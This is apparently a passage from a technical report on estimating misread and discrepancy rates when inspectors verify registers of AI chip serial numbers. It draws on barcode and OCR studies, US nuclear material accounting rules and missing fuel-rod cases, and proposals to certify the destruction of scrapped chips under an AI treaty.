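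These limits are per character, so the limit for a whole serial is higher. For a twelve-character serial, the Code 128 limit of one error in 2.8 million characters becomes one wrong serial in about 230,000. Secondary sources sometimes confuse the two rates. LabCE's *Barcode Reading and Accuracy*, a training page for laboratory staff, misstates the UPC-A limit of one error in 394,000 characters as one in 394,000 scans, which makes a twelve-digit code look twelve times as reliable as the test showed.

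A bigger problem is that the robot read the same labels hundreds of times. If misreads come mainly from a few badly printed labels, the sample size is 1,080 labels, not 31 million characters. By the rule of three, up to 0.28 percent of labels could then be prone to misreads, or 280 at a site with 100,000 chips. The tests also don't provide a usable no-read rate. In the first, the scanners kept trying until they had enough readings, and the summary of the second omits the no-reads that the software logged.

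Other experiments show how often codes cannot be read under worse conditions. In *EgoQR* (2024), software decoded 71 percent of the QR codes it located in pictures from head-worn cameras, and most of the failures were small, dense codes. In *Usability of a barcode scanning system as a means of data entry*, 24 people older than 60 succeeded on the first scan 68 percent of the time and within two scans 90 percent of the time.

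*Claycode* (2025) reports three experiments, of 600 scans each, with bent and partly covered codes on a screen. As the bending increased, QR codes stopped scanning, but only the Code 128 barcodes ever gave a wrong result. Damage to a two-dimensional code therefore seems to cause mostly no-reads, which are better than misreads.

Scanners also misread linear barcodes in ordinary use. For *Patient Misidentifications Caused by Errors in Standard Bar Code Technology* (2010), Snyder, Carter and colleagues collected hospital wristbands whose barcodes had produced wrong patient identifiers and rescanned them with five scanner models, using fresh prints of the same barcodes as controls. They concluded that linear barcodes are not failsafe.

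### What a check digit catches

Many codes include a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others. UPC-A multiplies the digits alternately by 3 and 1, adds the results, and chooses the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. For the short number 4721 the sum is

$$3\cdot4 + 7 + 3\cdot2 + 1 = 26$$

so the check digit is 4 and the label reads 47214. If a scanner takes the 7 for a 1, the total becomes 24 and the error shows. According to LabCE, the reader then discards the scan and tries again, so the check turns a misread into a no-read.

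This scheme catches every error in a single digit, because the error changes the total by 1 or 3 times a difference of less than 10, which is never a multiple of 10. It catches most swaps of neighbouring digits. Swapping the 4 and the 7 gives a total of 36, which fails the check, but swapping the 7 and the 2 gives 40, which passes. A swap changes the total by twice the difference between the digits, so the scheme misses pairs that differ by 5, or one in nine unequal pairs. It also misses every swap of digits two places apart, since they have the same multiplier. If several digits are wrong at random, about one misread in ten passes.

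Serials with letters need a larger scheme. One option is to number the 36 letters and digits from 0 to 35, multiply each character's number by a different multiplier between 1 and 36 for each position, and make the sum of the products a multiple of 37. Because 37 is prime, this catches every single-character error and every swap of two different characters, adjacent or not. The codes in *Claycode* carry a 16-bit check, which a random string would pass about once in 65,000 tries, and thousands of scans produced no false readings. It is unclear whether AI chip serials contain their own check character. Code 128 adds a check character to the barcode, but that does not help an inspector who types the printed number.

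A check digit cannot detect a label that is read correctly but attached to the wrong item. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, a study of scanning in British hospitals, describes one such risk, that staff assume a wristband's barcode is right when it belongs to someone else. Pharmacists surveyed for *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* described bottles with a valid barcode and the wrong drug inside, and colleagues who scanned one bottle and then used two. An inspector who scans the front box of a stack and assumes that the rest match would make the same mistake as those colleagues. The stickers that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly moved to dummy servers would also have passed any check-digit test.

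### People and cameras reading printed characters

Inspectors will have to type some serials, because barcodes wear off. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled error rates from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008. Typing the data once left errors in 0.29 percent of fields, typing it twice and comparing the two entries left errors in 0.14 percent, and optical scanning of forms left errors in 0.74 percent.

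Clinical fields are often shorter than a serial number. LabCE quotes a rate of one error per 300 keystrokes for a well-trained typist. At that rate, about 4 percent of twelve-character serials would contain an error. The clinical field most like a serial number is the vaccine lot number. *Incorporating Scannable Forms into Immunization Data Collection Processes* compared 200 typed and 200 scanned records with the paper forms. Typists got 1 percent of lot numbers and 2 percent of postal codes wrong, while the scanning software got 1.5 percent and 6 percent wrong. The typists' rate for lot numbers is based on only two errors, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

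Cameras with optical character recognition (OCR, software that turns pictures of text into text) could replace typing, but their accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. The specialised reader in *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) read 99.93 percent of number plates correctly in one collection of photographs and 97.12 percent in another, so its error rate was about forty times higher in the second.

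Text on electronics seems harder to read. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Integrated Circuit Text Spotting and Aesthetic Assessment* (Ng, Nazaruddin and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest with 20,000 images of chip packages. The best program scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines locating characters with identifying them, so the score cannot be converted into a misread rate. Programs confused similar characters, such as 6 and 9, and did badly when characters were rotated or broken.

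*E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a more recent dataset, covers hardware from data centres. People typed the model or part number visible in thousands of photographs, mostly from web shops, and the researchers checked whether the output of two programs contained it. An OCR program found the number in 35 percent of the photographs, and a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input) found it in 41 percent. These figures don't separate misreads from no-reads. They are probably far lower than an inspection would achieve, because half the photographs have less than 0.64 megapixels, an inspector can move the camera closer, and both programs were fairly small open models.

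### Radio tags

A radio tag transmits a stored number to a reader a few metres away, so nobody has to see a label. Its main problem is no-reads. *Distributed Inference and Query Processing for RFID Tracking and Monitoring* (2011) reports a laboratory test with 20 cases of five tagged items each. The average read rate was 85 percent, falling to 70 percent with a metal bar on each shelf. If five attempts to read the same tag were independent, all five would fail for about 8 tags in 100,000 at the 85 percent rate and 243 in 100,000 at the 70 percent rate.

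Data halls are full of metal, which does not always make tags harder to read. In *Smart Pipe System for a Shipyard 4.0* (2016), engineers testing battery-powered tags in a pipe workshop read them 95 percent of the time at 100 metres. This was further than the manufacturer promised, and the engineers attribute it to reflections from metal surfaces such as the ceiling.

Reading tags at long range causes duplicate reads. In the shelf experiment, the overlap rate between neighbouring readers was 25 percent at low power and 50 percent at high power. Software can merge the duplicates, but it must then determine which shelf the item is on. At a data centre, a reader might also pick up tags from the hall next door. Printed labels can cause duplicates too. GS1's *2D in Retail* (2025), a test report from the organisation that issues retail barcode standards, covers packages with a linear and a two-dimensional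 code side by side. If a board had two such codes in different formats, badly written software could list it as two items. None of these experiments measured how often people scan the same object twice by hand.

A radio tag is also only a label. Someone can peel it off one board and stick it on another.

### Reading the identity electronically

When software such as nvidia-smi reads a powered GPU's serial number, the number travels over a digital link with error checks, so accidental misreads should be extremely rare. But the inspector has to trust the computer that reports the number. An operator who controls the server could alter the software to return the serial number of a chip that has been removed from the building.

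Cryptographic attestation avoids this weakness. The manufacturer keeps a list of public keys that match the secret keys in its chips. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip combines with its secret key to produce a signature. The inspector then checks the signature against the public key. Nobody can feasibly produce the right signature without the secret key, and replaying an earlier response fails because the random number changes every time. Even one corrupted bit makes the signature check fail, so a transmission error causes a no-read rather than a misread.

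A chip can identify itself by signing an inspector's random number with a secret key, whereas anyone can copy a printed number. The signature shows that the key is reachable over the network, but not that the chip is in the rack. An operator could forward the random number to a stolen chip in another country and send back its answer. Inspectors could limit this by timing the response or by disconnecting the server from outside networks during the check. They would also have to trust that nobody has extracted the key.

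The method does not work on dead chips, boxed spares or servers that are switched off. An empty replica gives no response either, so a missing response does not show whether a chip is real. Suppose that 2 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site are unpowered (an invented figure) and that inspectors type those 2,000 serial numbers with the 1 percent error rate for lot numbers. They would make about 20 misreads, probably more than in all the electronic readings together. A thief would also want stolen chips to be counted among those that don't respond, so inspectors should check that group most closely, for example by reading the number in the die through the test pins.

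### Expected errors at a site with 100,000 chips

A misread rate of 1 in 10,000 would give about ten misreads at such a site, and so about ten missing and ten unlisted serials. The table converts the published rates in the same way. The barcode figures assume twelve-character serials and use the 95 percent upper limits.

| Method | Published error rate | Wrong readings per 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
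| Data Matrix in the laboratory (Ohio University) | at most 1 in 10.5 million characters | at most 0.1 |
| Code 128 in the laboratory (Ohio University) | at most 1 in 2.8 million characters | at most 0.4 |
| UPC-A in the laboratory (Ohio University) | at most 1 in 394,000 characters | at most 3 |
| Typed twice and compared (Garza and colleagues) | 0.14% of fields | 140 |
| Typed once (Garza and colleagues) | 0.29% of fields | 290 |
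| Vaccine lot numbers, typed once | 1% of lot numbers | 1,000 |
| Number plates read by camera, two collections | 0.07% and 2.88% of plates | 70 and 2,880 |

How identifiers are recorded matters more than any refinement of the statistics. Scanning good barcodes would leave almost no misreads to explain, while typing the identifiers would leave hundreds of pairs to reconcile.

### When a second reading helps

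Suppose that inspectors misread 1 chip in 10,000. Reading every chip once would leave about ten undetected misreads at the site. If they instead read every chip twice and the readings are independent, the two readings disagree for about 20 chips, which the inspectors read again. Both readings are wrong for only one chip in 100 million, or an expected 0.001 chips at the site.

Labels differ, however. Let $Q$ be the misread probability of a particular label, with average $p$ over all labels. The chance that both readings of a randomly chosen label are wrong is

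$$E[Q^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

If all labels are equally readable, the variance is zero and only $p^2$ is left. Suppose instead that scratches make the scanner misread ten labels every time, and that it never misreads the others. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but both readings are wrong for all ten labels. If a scratch turns an 8 into a 3 each time, the two readings also match.

Real second readings fall between these extremes. When the older volunteers missed a barcode, they had usually aimed badly. They failed to read 32 percent of barcodes on the first scan and 10 percent after two scans, as expected if the attempts were independent. For *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, two people separately transcribed old case lists, and the team checked every disagreement against the original. The error rate fell only from 1.60 to 1.01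 percent. If the two people's errors had been independent, less than 0.03 percent would have remained, so either both people misread the same entries in the same way, or the corrections were often wrong.

Two different programs can also fail on the same images. In the part of the *E-Waste-Bench* data that both programs read, one missed the part number in 62 percent of the photographs and the other in 59 percent. Both missed it in 56 percent, compared with the 36 percent expected if their failures were independent. The true overlap is somewhat smaller, because the researchers used the OCR text wherever the other program gave none. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as a Zero-Shot Learning Alternative* (2026) tested five older models on number plates, and all five failed completely on the same three images, which were blurred, worn or dark.

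Consistent answers from one reader are even weaker evidence that a reading is correct. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which used eye-chart symbols, Google's Gemini in its fast mode was 96 percent consistent with itself but only 43 percent accurate. A second reading should therefore use a different source of information from the first, such as the chip's electronic response if the first reading used the barcode.

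Repeated readings can also be used to estimate how many chips nobody has read. Jacobsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliable Identification of RFID Tags Using Multiple Independent Reader Sessions*, derive a method for radio tags. If two sessions both find $k_1$ tags, and $k_2$ tags turn up in only one session, the estimated no-read rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k_2}{2k_1 + k_2}$$

and the expected number missed by both is about $N\hat p^2$. With 100,000 tags and a true no-read rate of 1 percent, this gives ten tags, correctly, if the sessions are independent.

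Suppose instead that 500 of the tags sit in blind spots that no reader can reach, and that ordinary failures bring the overall miss rate to 1 percent. Two sessions would then miss about 502 tags, but the formula would give an estimate of about 2.5, because tags that are never read appear in neither session's data. Jacobsen and colleagues recommend extra sessions when independence is doubtful, and suggest moving the items or the readers between sessions. In a data centre, only moving the reader is practical. The book list is also a better guide than the formula, since it shows which 502 tags to look for.

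### From the laboratory to a data hall

Nobody appears to have published a misread, no-read or duplicate-read rate for serial numbers on AI chips. *E-Waste-Bench* comes closest, but its instructions were to leave serial numbers out. The Ohio tests probably understate error rates in a data hall, because the robot held fresh labels at a fixed distance. An inspector may have to pull a server out of its rack to see the boards, and a cable or heatsink may hide the label. Software can also do much worse on field pictures than on clean ones. A program that Lobandi and colleagues trained to identify the type of part was right for 85 percent of catalogue photographs but only 42 percent of those from marketplaces and auctions.

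Error rates also vary by staff and site. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports on four research sites that used the same double-entry system, each with more than a million entries. Before correction, the error rate ranged from 0.015 percent at the best site to 2.12 percent at the worst. An inspector who applied one site's rate to another could be wrong by a factor of about 140.

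An inspectorate would do better to measure its own misread rate during each visit by having a second team reread a random sample of boards with a different method. By the rule of three, to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would have to reread about 30,000 different labels without finding an error, which is nearly a third of the site. But if 1 percent of readings were wrong, a sample of only 300 labels would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error.

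## Audits of inventories that are tracked item by item

Rereading a sample of labels shows how often inspectors misread them, but not how often the records are wrong. Evidence on wrong records must come from organisations that have checked a list of identified items against the items on site. US nuclear plants have done this for decades, and the government has published detailed accounts of what went wrong at some of them.

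### Separate rules for bulk material and items

The strictest US rules cover sites with at least five formula kilograms of weapons-usable material, which is 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium. *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), contains one test for bulk material and another for items.

The operator takes an inventory of bulk material at least every six months. The operator must investigate any difference from the books that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed amount, such as 300 g of uranium-235. The standard error, which is the same quantity as sigma-MUF, must stay below 0.1 percent of the active inventory, roughly the material whose measurements affect the balance. With an active inventory of 1,000 kg of uranium-235, a standard error of 0.99 kg would be acceptable, and the operator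 would not have to investigate a difference of 2.9 kg.

The rule for items, 10 CFR 74.55, applies to uniquely identified items that are sealed or stored in a vault and whose contents have been measured and independently confirmed. The operator checks a random sample of them. The sampling plan must have at least a 99 percent chance of detecting losses that total five formula kilograms across the plant. The rule does not use a standard error.

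The time allowed for detecting a loss depends on how useful the item would be to a thief. The eCFR defines Category IA material as material directly usable in a nuclear explosive, and Category IB as everything else. Items too big or heavy for one person to carry off unnoticed count as IB, as do containers with very little material. The operator must detect a loss of IA items within 30 days if they were in a vault, and within three working days if they were in most other parts of the plant. For IB items, the limits are 60 days and seven days.

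The item rule specifies a detection probability but no false alarm probability. This fits the IAEA's position that material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for items, because a threshold then doesn't need to allow for ordinary variation. In practice, an operator who cannot find a single 60-gram item has to respond, even though a difference almost fifty times larger in bulk material might need no investigation.

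### How many items to check

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which enforces these rules, explains how to comply with them in a guide called NUREG-1280. The 2013 draft revision, NRC's *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Material Control and Accounting Plan*, gives a formula for the sample size:

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in a group, $d$ is the smallest number of missing items that could add up to five formula kilograms, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of overlooking such a loss, which is 0.01. Each missing item has a chance of about $1 - n/N$ of being left out of the sample, so all $d$ are left out with a probability of about $(1-n/N)^d$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

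For example, if a group has 400 items and the largest holds a quarter of a formula kilogram, $d$ is 20 and the operator has to check 83 items. The operator must calculate $d$ from the largest item, not the average one, because an informed thief would take the largest items.

When the sample reveals a missing item, the operator draws a second sample twice as large from the same group. If the second sample also reveals a problem, the operator has to inventory everything. In the example, if 19 more items were missing, the chance that the second sample would include none of them would be less than 1 in 25,000.

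This procedure would work badly at a data centre because it assumes that an honest site has no discrepancies. Suppose an agreement requires a 99 percent chance of detecting the theft of 100 chips from a site with 100,000. The formula gives a sample of about 4,500. If the site has ten wrong records that its staff cannot quickly explain, the first sample has a 37 percent chance of including at least one of them. About one in five inspections of an honest site like this would end in a count of all 100,000 chips.

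### When an item cannot be found

The 1995 edition of NRC's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting* sets out how staff should respond when an item is not in its recorded place. They first treat it as a discrepancy and record the time. If they have not resolved it within 8 hours for Category IA or 24 hours for Category IB, they declare an alarm. They normally declare the item missing after 24 hours for IA and three working days for the rest.

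Staff first trace the item's identity and location back to the original records. They look for it in other areas in case someone moved it without a form, and question everyone who handled it. They then recount all items of that type and search among items that look similar. The search must continue through weekends and holidays. If the item was unsealed, staff need the NRC's permission to end the search before they find it or obtain evidence that it was destroyed.

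Operators also have to meet a standard of evidence to explain a discrepancy. They can attribute it to a record-keeping error if they have direct evidence, such as the original data sheet, or two independent pieces of indirect evidence. If they believe someone destroyed an item without recording it, they need independent confirmation, for instance from two people who saw it go into the process.

The guide also covers the null model, meaning the discrepancies to expect when nobody has stolen anything. Operators must predict how many false alarms will come from measurement and process variation, but not from transcription mistakes, which investigation should correctly resolve. Any alarm that remains unresolved after investigation should then be a good indicator of a real loss. One passage limits unresolved false alarms of five formula kilograms or more to fewer than one every five years, and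 another to fewer than one every ten.

For chips, the weak assumption is that investigation resolves every mistake. Suppose that the number of discrepancies before investigation is Poisson with mean 30, and that staff explain each one independently with probability $r$. The number left unexplained is Poisson with mean $30(1-r)$. If staff explain 14 out of 15, two remain on average, as at the earlier example site, where the inspector raises an alarm at seven. If they explain only four out of five, six remain on average, and the false alarm probability at the same threshold rises from 0.45 percent to 39 percent.

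The threshold therefore makes sense only if the amount of searching is specified. An agreement could set deadlines like the NRC's, so that a missing serial number becomes an unresolved item after a fixed number of days, regardless of who does the search.

Accepting explanations too easily makes thefts harder to detect. At the same example site, if a thief takes seven chips and has a 50 percent chance of inventing a convincing excuse for each, the chance of an alarm falls from 100 to 29 percent. This is a good reason to require independent evidence, as the NRC does, even though it will leave some honest mistakes unexplained and raise the expected number of discrepancies.

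### The missing fuel rods at Millstone

Power reactors follow looser rules than these, with one physical inventory a year. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the reactors keep track of used fuel. A reactor's fuel consists of thin metal rods bundled into assemblies, which go into a deep pool of water after use. Staff sometimes take an assembly apart to remove a damaged rod, which they store separately.

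Staff at Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut took an assembly apart in 1972. When they put it back together two years later, they left out two damaged rods and stored them in a container in the pool. Records from 1979 and 1980 list the rods, but the pool maps after 1980 show neither the rods nor the container.

For twenty years, nobody noticed that the rods were missing. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2002), someone accidentally removed the rods' location when revising the map in 1980, and staff had not kept up the inventory cards from 1979. The yearly inventories relied on these faulty records, so they never showed the loss. In June 2000, engineers checking old records against the pool found the discrepancy. They first thought it was a record-keeping problem, but a search of the pool failed to find the rods.

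The investigation cost $9 million, Nuclear Engineering International reported, but could not establish exactly where the rods were. It named four possible sites, which NRC (2002) lists as two waste dumps, the Millstone pool and a pool in California. The operator's best explanation was that workers mistook the rods for monitoring instruments of similar size and shape and cut them up in late 1979, and that the pieces later left with other waste. The NRC agreed that a waste site was the most likely place and found no evidence of theft. It fined the plant's current owner $288,000, three times the base penalty.

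The errors at Millstone differ from every event in the earlier table of discrepancies. The rods were absent from both the pool and the maps, so comparing the two would have found no missing or unlisted serials, and changing the threshold would not have helped.

To prevent this with chips, nobody should be able to delete a serial from the register, only to add a record that the chip has left. The inspector can check for deletions by comparing the book lists from two successive inspections. Every serial on the older list should either appear on the newer one or have a removal record. Any serial that does neither is a discrepancy, even if the chips on site match the current list.

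A chip could also be lost through mistaken identity if a technician clearing out dead boards threw away a working one. NRC's *Special Nuclear Material Control and Accounting System for Non-Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2018), a draft guide for reactors and storage sites, advises operators to mark look-alike items that contain no nuclear material.

### Similar cases at other reactors

After Millstone, the NRC told its inspectors to look for loose rods at other plants. In 2004, inspectors at Vermont Yankee asked about two pieces of rod that were supposed to be in a container at the bottom of the pool. The pieces were not there, and the plant's yearly inventories had not confirmed that they were still in the container. Staff found them three months later in a different container in the same pool, after spending several million dollars on the search and a review of procedures.

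Humboldt Bay in California reported a loss in the same year. According to one of its records, three rod segments were in the pool in 1968, but according to shipping records, the whole assembly, including the segments, was sent for reprocessing in 1969. When GAO published its report, the plant had searched the pool but had not conclusively found the segments.

| Plant | Missing items | Separated from their assembly | Noticed | Explanation as of 2005 |
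|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone 1 | 2 rods | 1972 | 2000 | Probably cut up by mistake and sent to a waste site |
| Vermont Yankee | 2 rod pieces | 1979 | 2004 | Found in another container in the pool |
| Humboldt Bay | 3 rod segments | By 1968 | 2004 | None; records conflict |
| Unnamed plant | 1 rod segment | 1974 | 2001 | Staff probably failed to put it in its basket |

Several other losses were minor. One plant shipped an extra rod in 1990, discovered the error the next year and corrected its records. Other plants reported fuel as lost when, according to the NRC, it was still somewhere inside the plant. GAO did not report evidence of theft in any of these cases.

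All eight items in the table were loose rods or parts of rods. A whole assembly can weigh over half a ton and has its own serial number, but the regulations did not specifically require plants to track the pieces once someone had taken an assembly apart. Staff at one plant weren't sure how many fragments its two storage baskets held. The equivalent in a data centre would be boards outside servers, such as spares and boards awaiting repair or in transit. The error rate for those is probably higher than for boards in racks, so inspectors should estimate it separately.

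Plants also differed in what they treated as a physical inventory. Some identified every assembly by serial number, while others counted pieces, compared a map with the storage racks, or checked only the fuel that had moved since the last audit. At one plant, the yearly inventory was an office review of paperwork, and staff had never opened the storage container to check the records. An NRC official told GAO that nobody had thought the term needed explaining. The NRC had stopped its routine inspections of these accounts in 1988.

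If two data centres each report no discrepancies, their reports mean little until the inspector knows how staff checked the chips. An agreement on chips should define an inventory as reading every serial number from the board or the chip itself, and should treat a chip as unverified if nobody could read its serial number.

### Errors that arrive in groups

The three named plants lost seven items in three events. The rods at Millstone disappeared together, and so did the pieces at Vermont Yankee. An inspector who treated the seven losses as independent would have the wrong variance. If events follow a Poisson distribution and each involves $b$ items, the variance of the total number of items is larger than its mean by the factor

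$$\frac{E[b^2]}{E[b]} = \frac{2^2+2^2+3^2}{2+2+3} \approx 2.4$$

Three events are far too few to estimate this factor for reactors, let alone for chips, whose batches could be much larger. But as with late shipments of chips, the inspector should count events as well as serial numbers.

Errors also cluster by site, since staff at a site follow the same procedures. Vermont Yankee's procedures covered whole assemblies but not pieces, which put every loose piece at that plant at risk. Error rates differ between people too, so NUREG-1280 asks operators to track human errors closely enough to tell when a particular person, procedure or process leads to more of them than expected. Such differences produce the overdispersion that the beta-binomial and negative binomial models describe.

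Discoveries also cluster in time, because mistakes accumulate until a proper check reveals them all at once. Each item in the table was found to be missing at least 25 years after it was separated. Millstone and Humboldt Bay both discovered that items were missing while reviewing their records to prepare for moving fuel to dry storage.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a data centre fails to record ten removals a year and nobody has checked its serial numbers against the register for five years. These unrecorded removals would leave about 50 serials missing at the first inspection and about ten at each yearly inspection after that. If the inspector sets the alarm threshold on the assumption that ten will be missing, with a false alarm probability of at most 1 percent, the threshold is 19 and the first inspection will almost certainly reach it. It makes more sense to use the first inspection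 to correct the register and to start testing with the second. The disadvantage is that correcting the register hides any earlier theft.

Once a site has a history, the inspector can also compare each new difference with earlier ones. The federal rules for bulk material require this comparison when a difference exceeds three standard errors, and the operator must report the difference if it also exceeds three standard deviations calculated from the plant's earlier differences. For chips, this comparison would adjust for a site's carelessness without anyone having to model it. But it would miss a thief who took the same number of chips every year from the start, because the thefts would be part of the history.

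### Why the cases give no error rate

Dividing the missing rods by the number of rods in American pools would not give a reliable error rate for items. GAO described these plants because something had gone wrong, and such a report would rarely include mistakes that staff corrected within a day. There were probably also losses that nobody had found. At some plants the NRC's inspectors could not confirm that the loose rods were present, because the containers were closed or the water was murky.

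Discrepancies in chip inventories are less likely to have innocent explanations than those in spent fuel inventories. Spent fuel can kill an unshielded person within minutes, so the NRC considered its theft very unlikely. A missing rod is therefore much more likely to be explained by a clerical error than by theft. A GPU is harmless, portable and easy to sell, so the same kind of discrepancy is stronger evidence of theft at a data centre than in a fuel pool.

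Retail studies do have a proper denominator, since researchers can count whole shops. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, found that 65 percent of the inventory records they examined were wrong. But each record gave the quantity of one product, and a record of 104 units is wrong if the shelf holds 103. If each unit independently has a 1 percent chance of being miscounted and the errors never cancel, a product with 104 units will have a wrong record 65 percent of the time. If the same shop listed every unit by serial number, about 1 percent of its entries would be wrong. The retail figure shows that ordinary businesses tolerate a lot of bad records, but an inspector can't use it as $p$.

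An inspectorate could collect its own data on the discrepancy rate by requiring every operator to log the number of serials checked and all discrepancies, including those that staff resolve within the hour. The log would have to separate discrepancies by cause, since the rates of misreads and unrecorded removals have different denominators.

The quality of such a log depends on how people count. GAO's 2002 guide to best practice in physical counts recommends blind counts, in which the counters cannot see the inventory records. It also recommends recounts and having different people count the stock and look after it. The NRC's draft guide of 2018 likewise advises reactor operators to keep the inventory programme independent of operations. In a blind count of serial numbers, the scanner should store each reading without showing the expected number or whether the reading matches it. Otherwise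 a tired technician may simply confirm the expected number, and the log will show an error rate close to zero.

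## Treaty proposals and sampling checks on chips reported as scrapped

An inspector could use a good log of discrepancies to see how often chips drop out of the records by mistake, but not to detect false scrap claims, which list a chip as broken when it still works and has been sold.

The loss-rate test, which compares the year's reported failures with the expected number, is a weak defence because an operator who diverts chips can influence the total. Suppose an inspector expects 3,000 failures a year at a site with 100,000 chips, but only 2,500 chips fail because the site has unusually good cooling. The operator can report 500 working chips as dead, and the total will match the inspector's estimate. No alarm threshold can catch this, because there is no excess. The operator also knows the site's true failure rate better than the inspector does.

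Instead of predicting how many chips should have failed, an inspector can check the claims themselves, either all of them or a random sample.

### A draft agreement that counts dead chips as working

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking every claim that chips have been scrapped. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The paper contains the full text of a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs. Article V of the treaty covers chips.

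The proposal would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each country would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities and send a register of them to the coalition's technical body. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips and how they are connected, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors watch.

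The register must also include serial numbers or other unique identifiers, but only "where available". This exception matters for a statistical test because inspectors can count chips that have no recorded identifier but cannot match them to the register.

Paragraph 7 of Article V covers scrap. Broken, defective, surplus and otherwise decommissioned chips count as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight, or salvage or resell its parts without permission. Each destruction produces a certificate. The draft leaves the details to a still unwritten annex, so it does not require certificates to carry the chip's serial number. The annex would need to add that requirement, because otherwise an operator could use one certificate to explain the absence of any chip.

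### How the rule removes failures from the test

Let $B$ be the number of serials on the last verified list, $A$ the number that have arrived since, $T$ the number that have left in approved transfers, and $C$ the number with a destruction certificate. The book list should then contain

$$L = B + A - T - C$$

serials, whether or not the chips work. In ordinary bookkeeping the last term would be the number of chips that the operator reports as scrapped, and the inspector would need a forecast of failures to judge it. Under Article V an inspector has watched every destruction. If 3,000 chips die in a year and 2,400 of them have certificates, the other 600 must still be in storage, where the inspector can read their labels. A dead chip that is neither in storage nor certified is a missing serial like any other.

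The null model therefore no longer includes failures, only unexplained missing serial numbers. If ordinary errors produce two of those on average at the example site, the inspector can reliably detect a theft of as few as seven chips, compared with about 1,900 for the loss-rate test with an uncertain failure rate. A hidden defect like the one at Titan would fill the storage room with failed chips but would not raise an alarm.

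The rule introduces one new source of error, because someone has to record a serial number on every certificate. If inspectors typed 3,000 numbers a year at the 0.29 percent error rate from clinical research, about nine certificates would be wrong. Each would leave a serial on the book list with no board to match it. The expected number of missing serials would rise from two to about eleven, and the alarm threshold for a 1 percent false alarm probability would rise from seven to 20. Nobody can re-read the label of a shredded board, so inspectors should check each number against the book list before the board is shredded. Most typing errors would produce a number that is not on the list, and the inspector could correct them on the spot.

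### What the rule costs

An operator has to store scrapped chips until someone certifies their destruction. If 3,000 chips fail each year and an inspector comes every quarter, the operator has to store up to 750 boards. That would fill about 94 eight-GPU servers, a small number for a site with 12,500. Working chips that are retired are harder to store because they are worth stealing and many can be retired at once. An operator who replaces 20,000 old chips has to guard all of them.

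Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests a compulsory storage period long enough to make chips unusable or obsolete before they are destroyed. Inspectors would then have less need to supervise the shredding, but with a five-year period the example site would accumulate 15,000 dead boards.

Returns to manufacturers would probably cause the most difficulty. An operator with a faulty board under warranty normally wants to send it back for a replacement. Article V treats this as a transfer requiring 14 days' notice, so about 115 boards at the example site would be waiting at any time. Each board would stay on the register throughout, and the manufacturer's repair centre would need its own book list and inspections. It is also unclear whether a manufacturer could reuse a working part from a dead board, since the draft prohibits salvage without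 permission.

Companies will worry about confidentiality too. The register reveals where an operator's chips are and how they are connected, and records of dead chips could show how reliable a manufacturer's products are. Baker points out that governments have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The destruction rule is less intrusive than a loss-rate test in one respect, because inspectors don't need to know why a chip died. A loss-rate test depends on the chips' age, temperature and workload.

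The rule cannot help with chips lost before it began. Suppose an operator bought 100,000 chips two years before the agreement and now registers 94,000, explaining that the other 6,000 failed and were scrapped. These chips have no certificates, so the inspector must rely on the loss-rate test. A 3 percent annual failure rate would explain a loss of about 6,000. But if that rate is uncertain by half a percentage point, the expected total over two years is uncertain by about 1,000 chips, and the inspector could not rule out that a thousand or more of the missing chips still work.

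Scher and colleagues would look for such chips with sales records, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites). They think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Chips falsely reported as scrapped in the past could well be in groups too small to find this way, so there is a good case for starting a register early, even if the rest of an agreement takes years to negotiate.

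### Registers and audits in other proposals

Baker uses a hypothetical treaty, without recommending its adoption, to show that methods from nuclear arms control could verify a register of chips. The treaty would allow data-centre chips only in production plants, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors would choose a random sample of identifiers from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips. An operator might always claim that a requested chip had just left, so Baker suggests requiring operators to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

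Baker also considers false scrap claims, such as a report that chips were melted when they were not. The remedy is an "elimination inspection", in which inspectors watch a specified destruction procedure and leave cameras running when they are away. Article V, which came two years later, is close to this.

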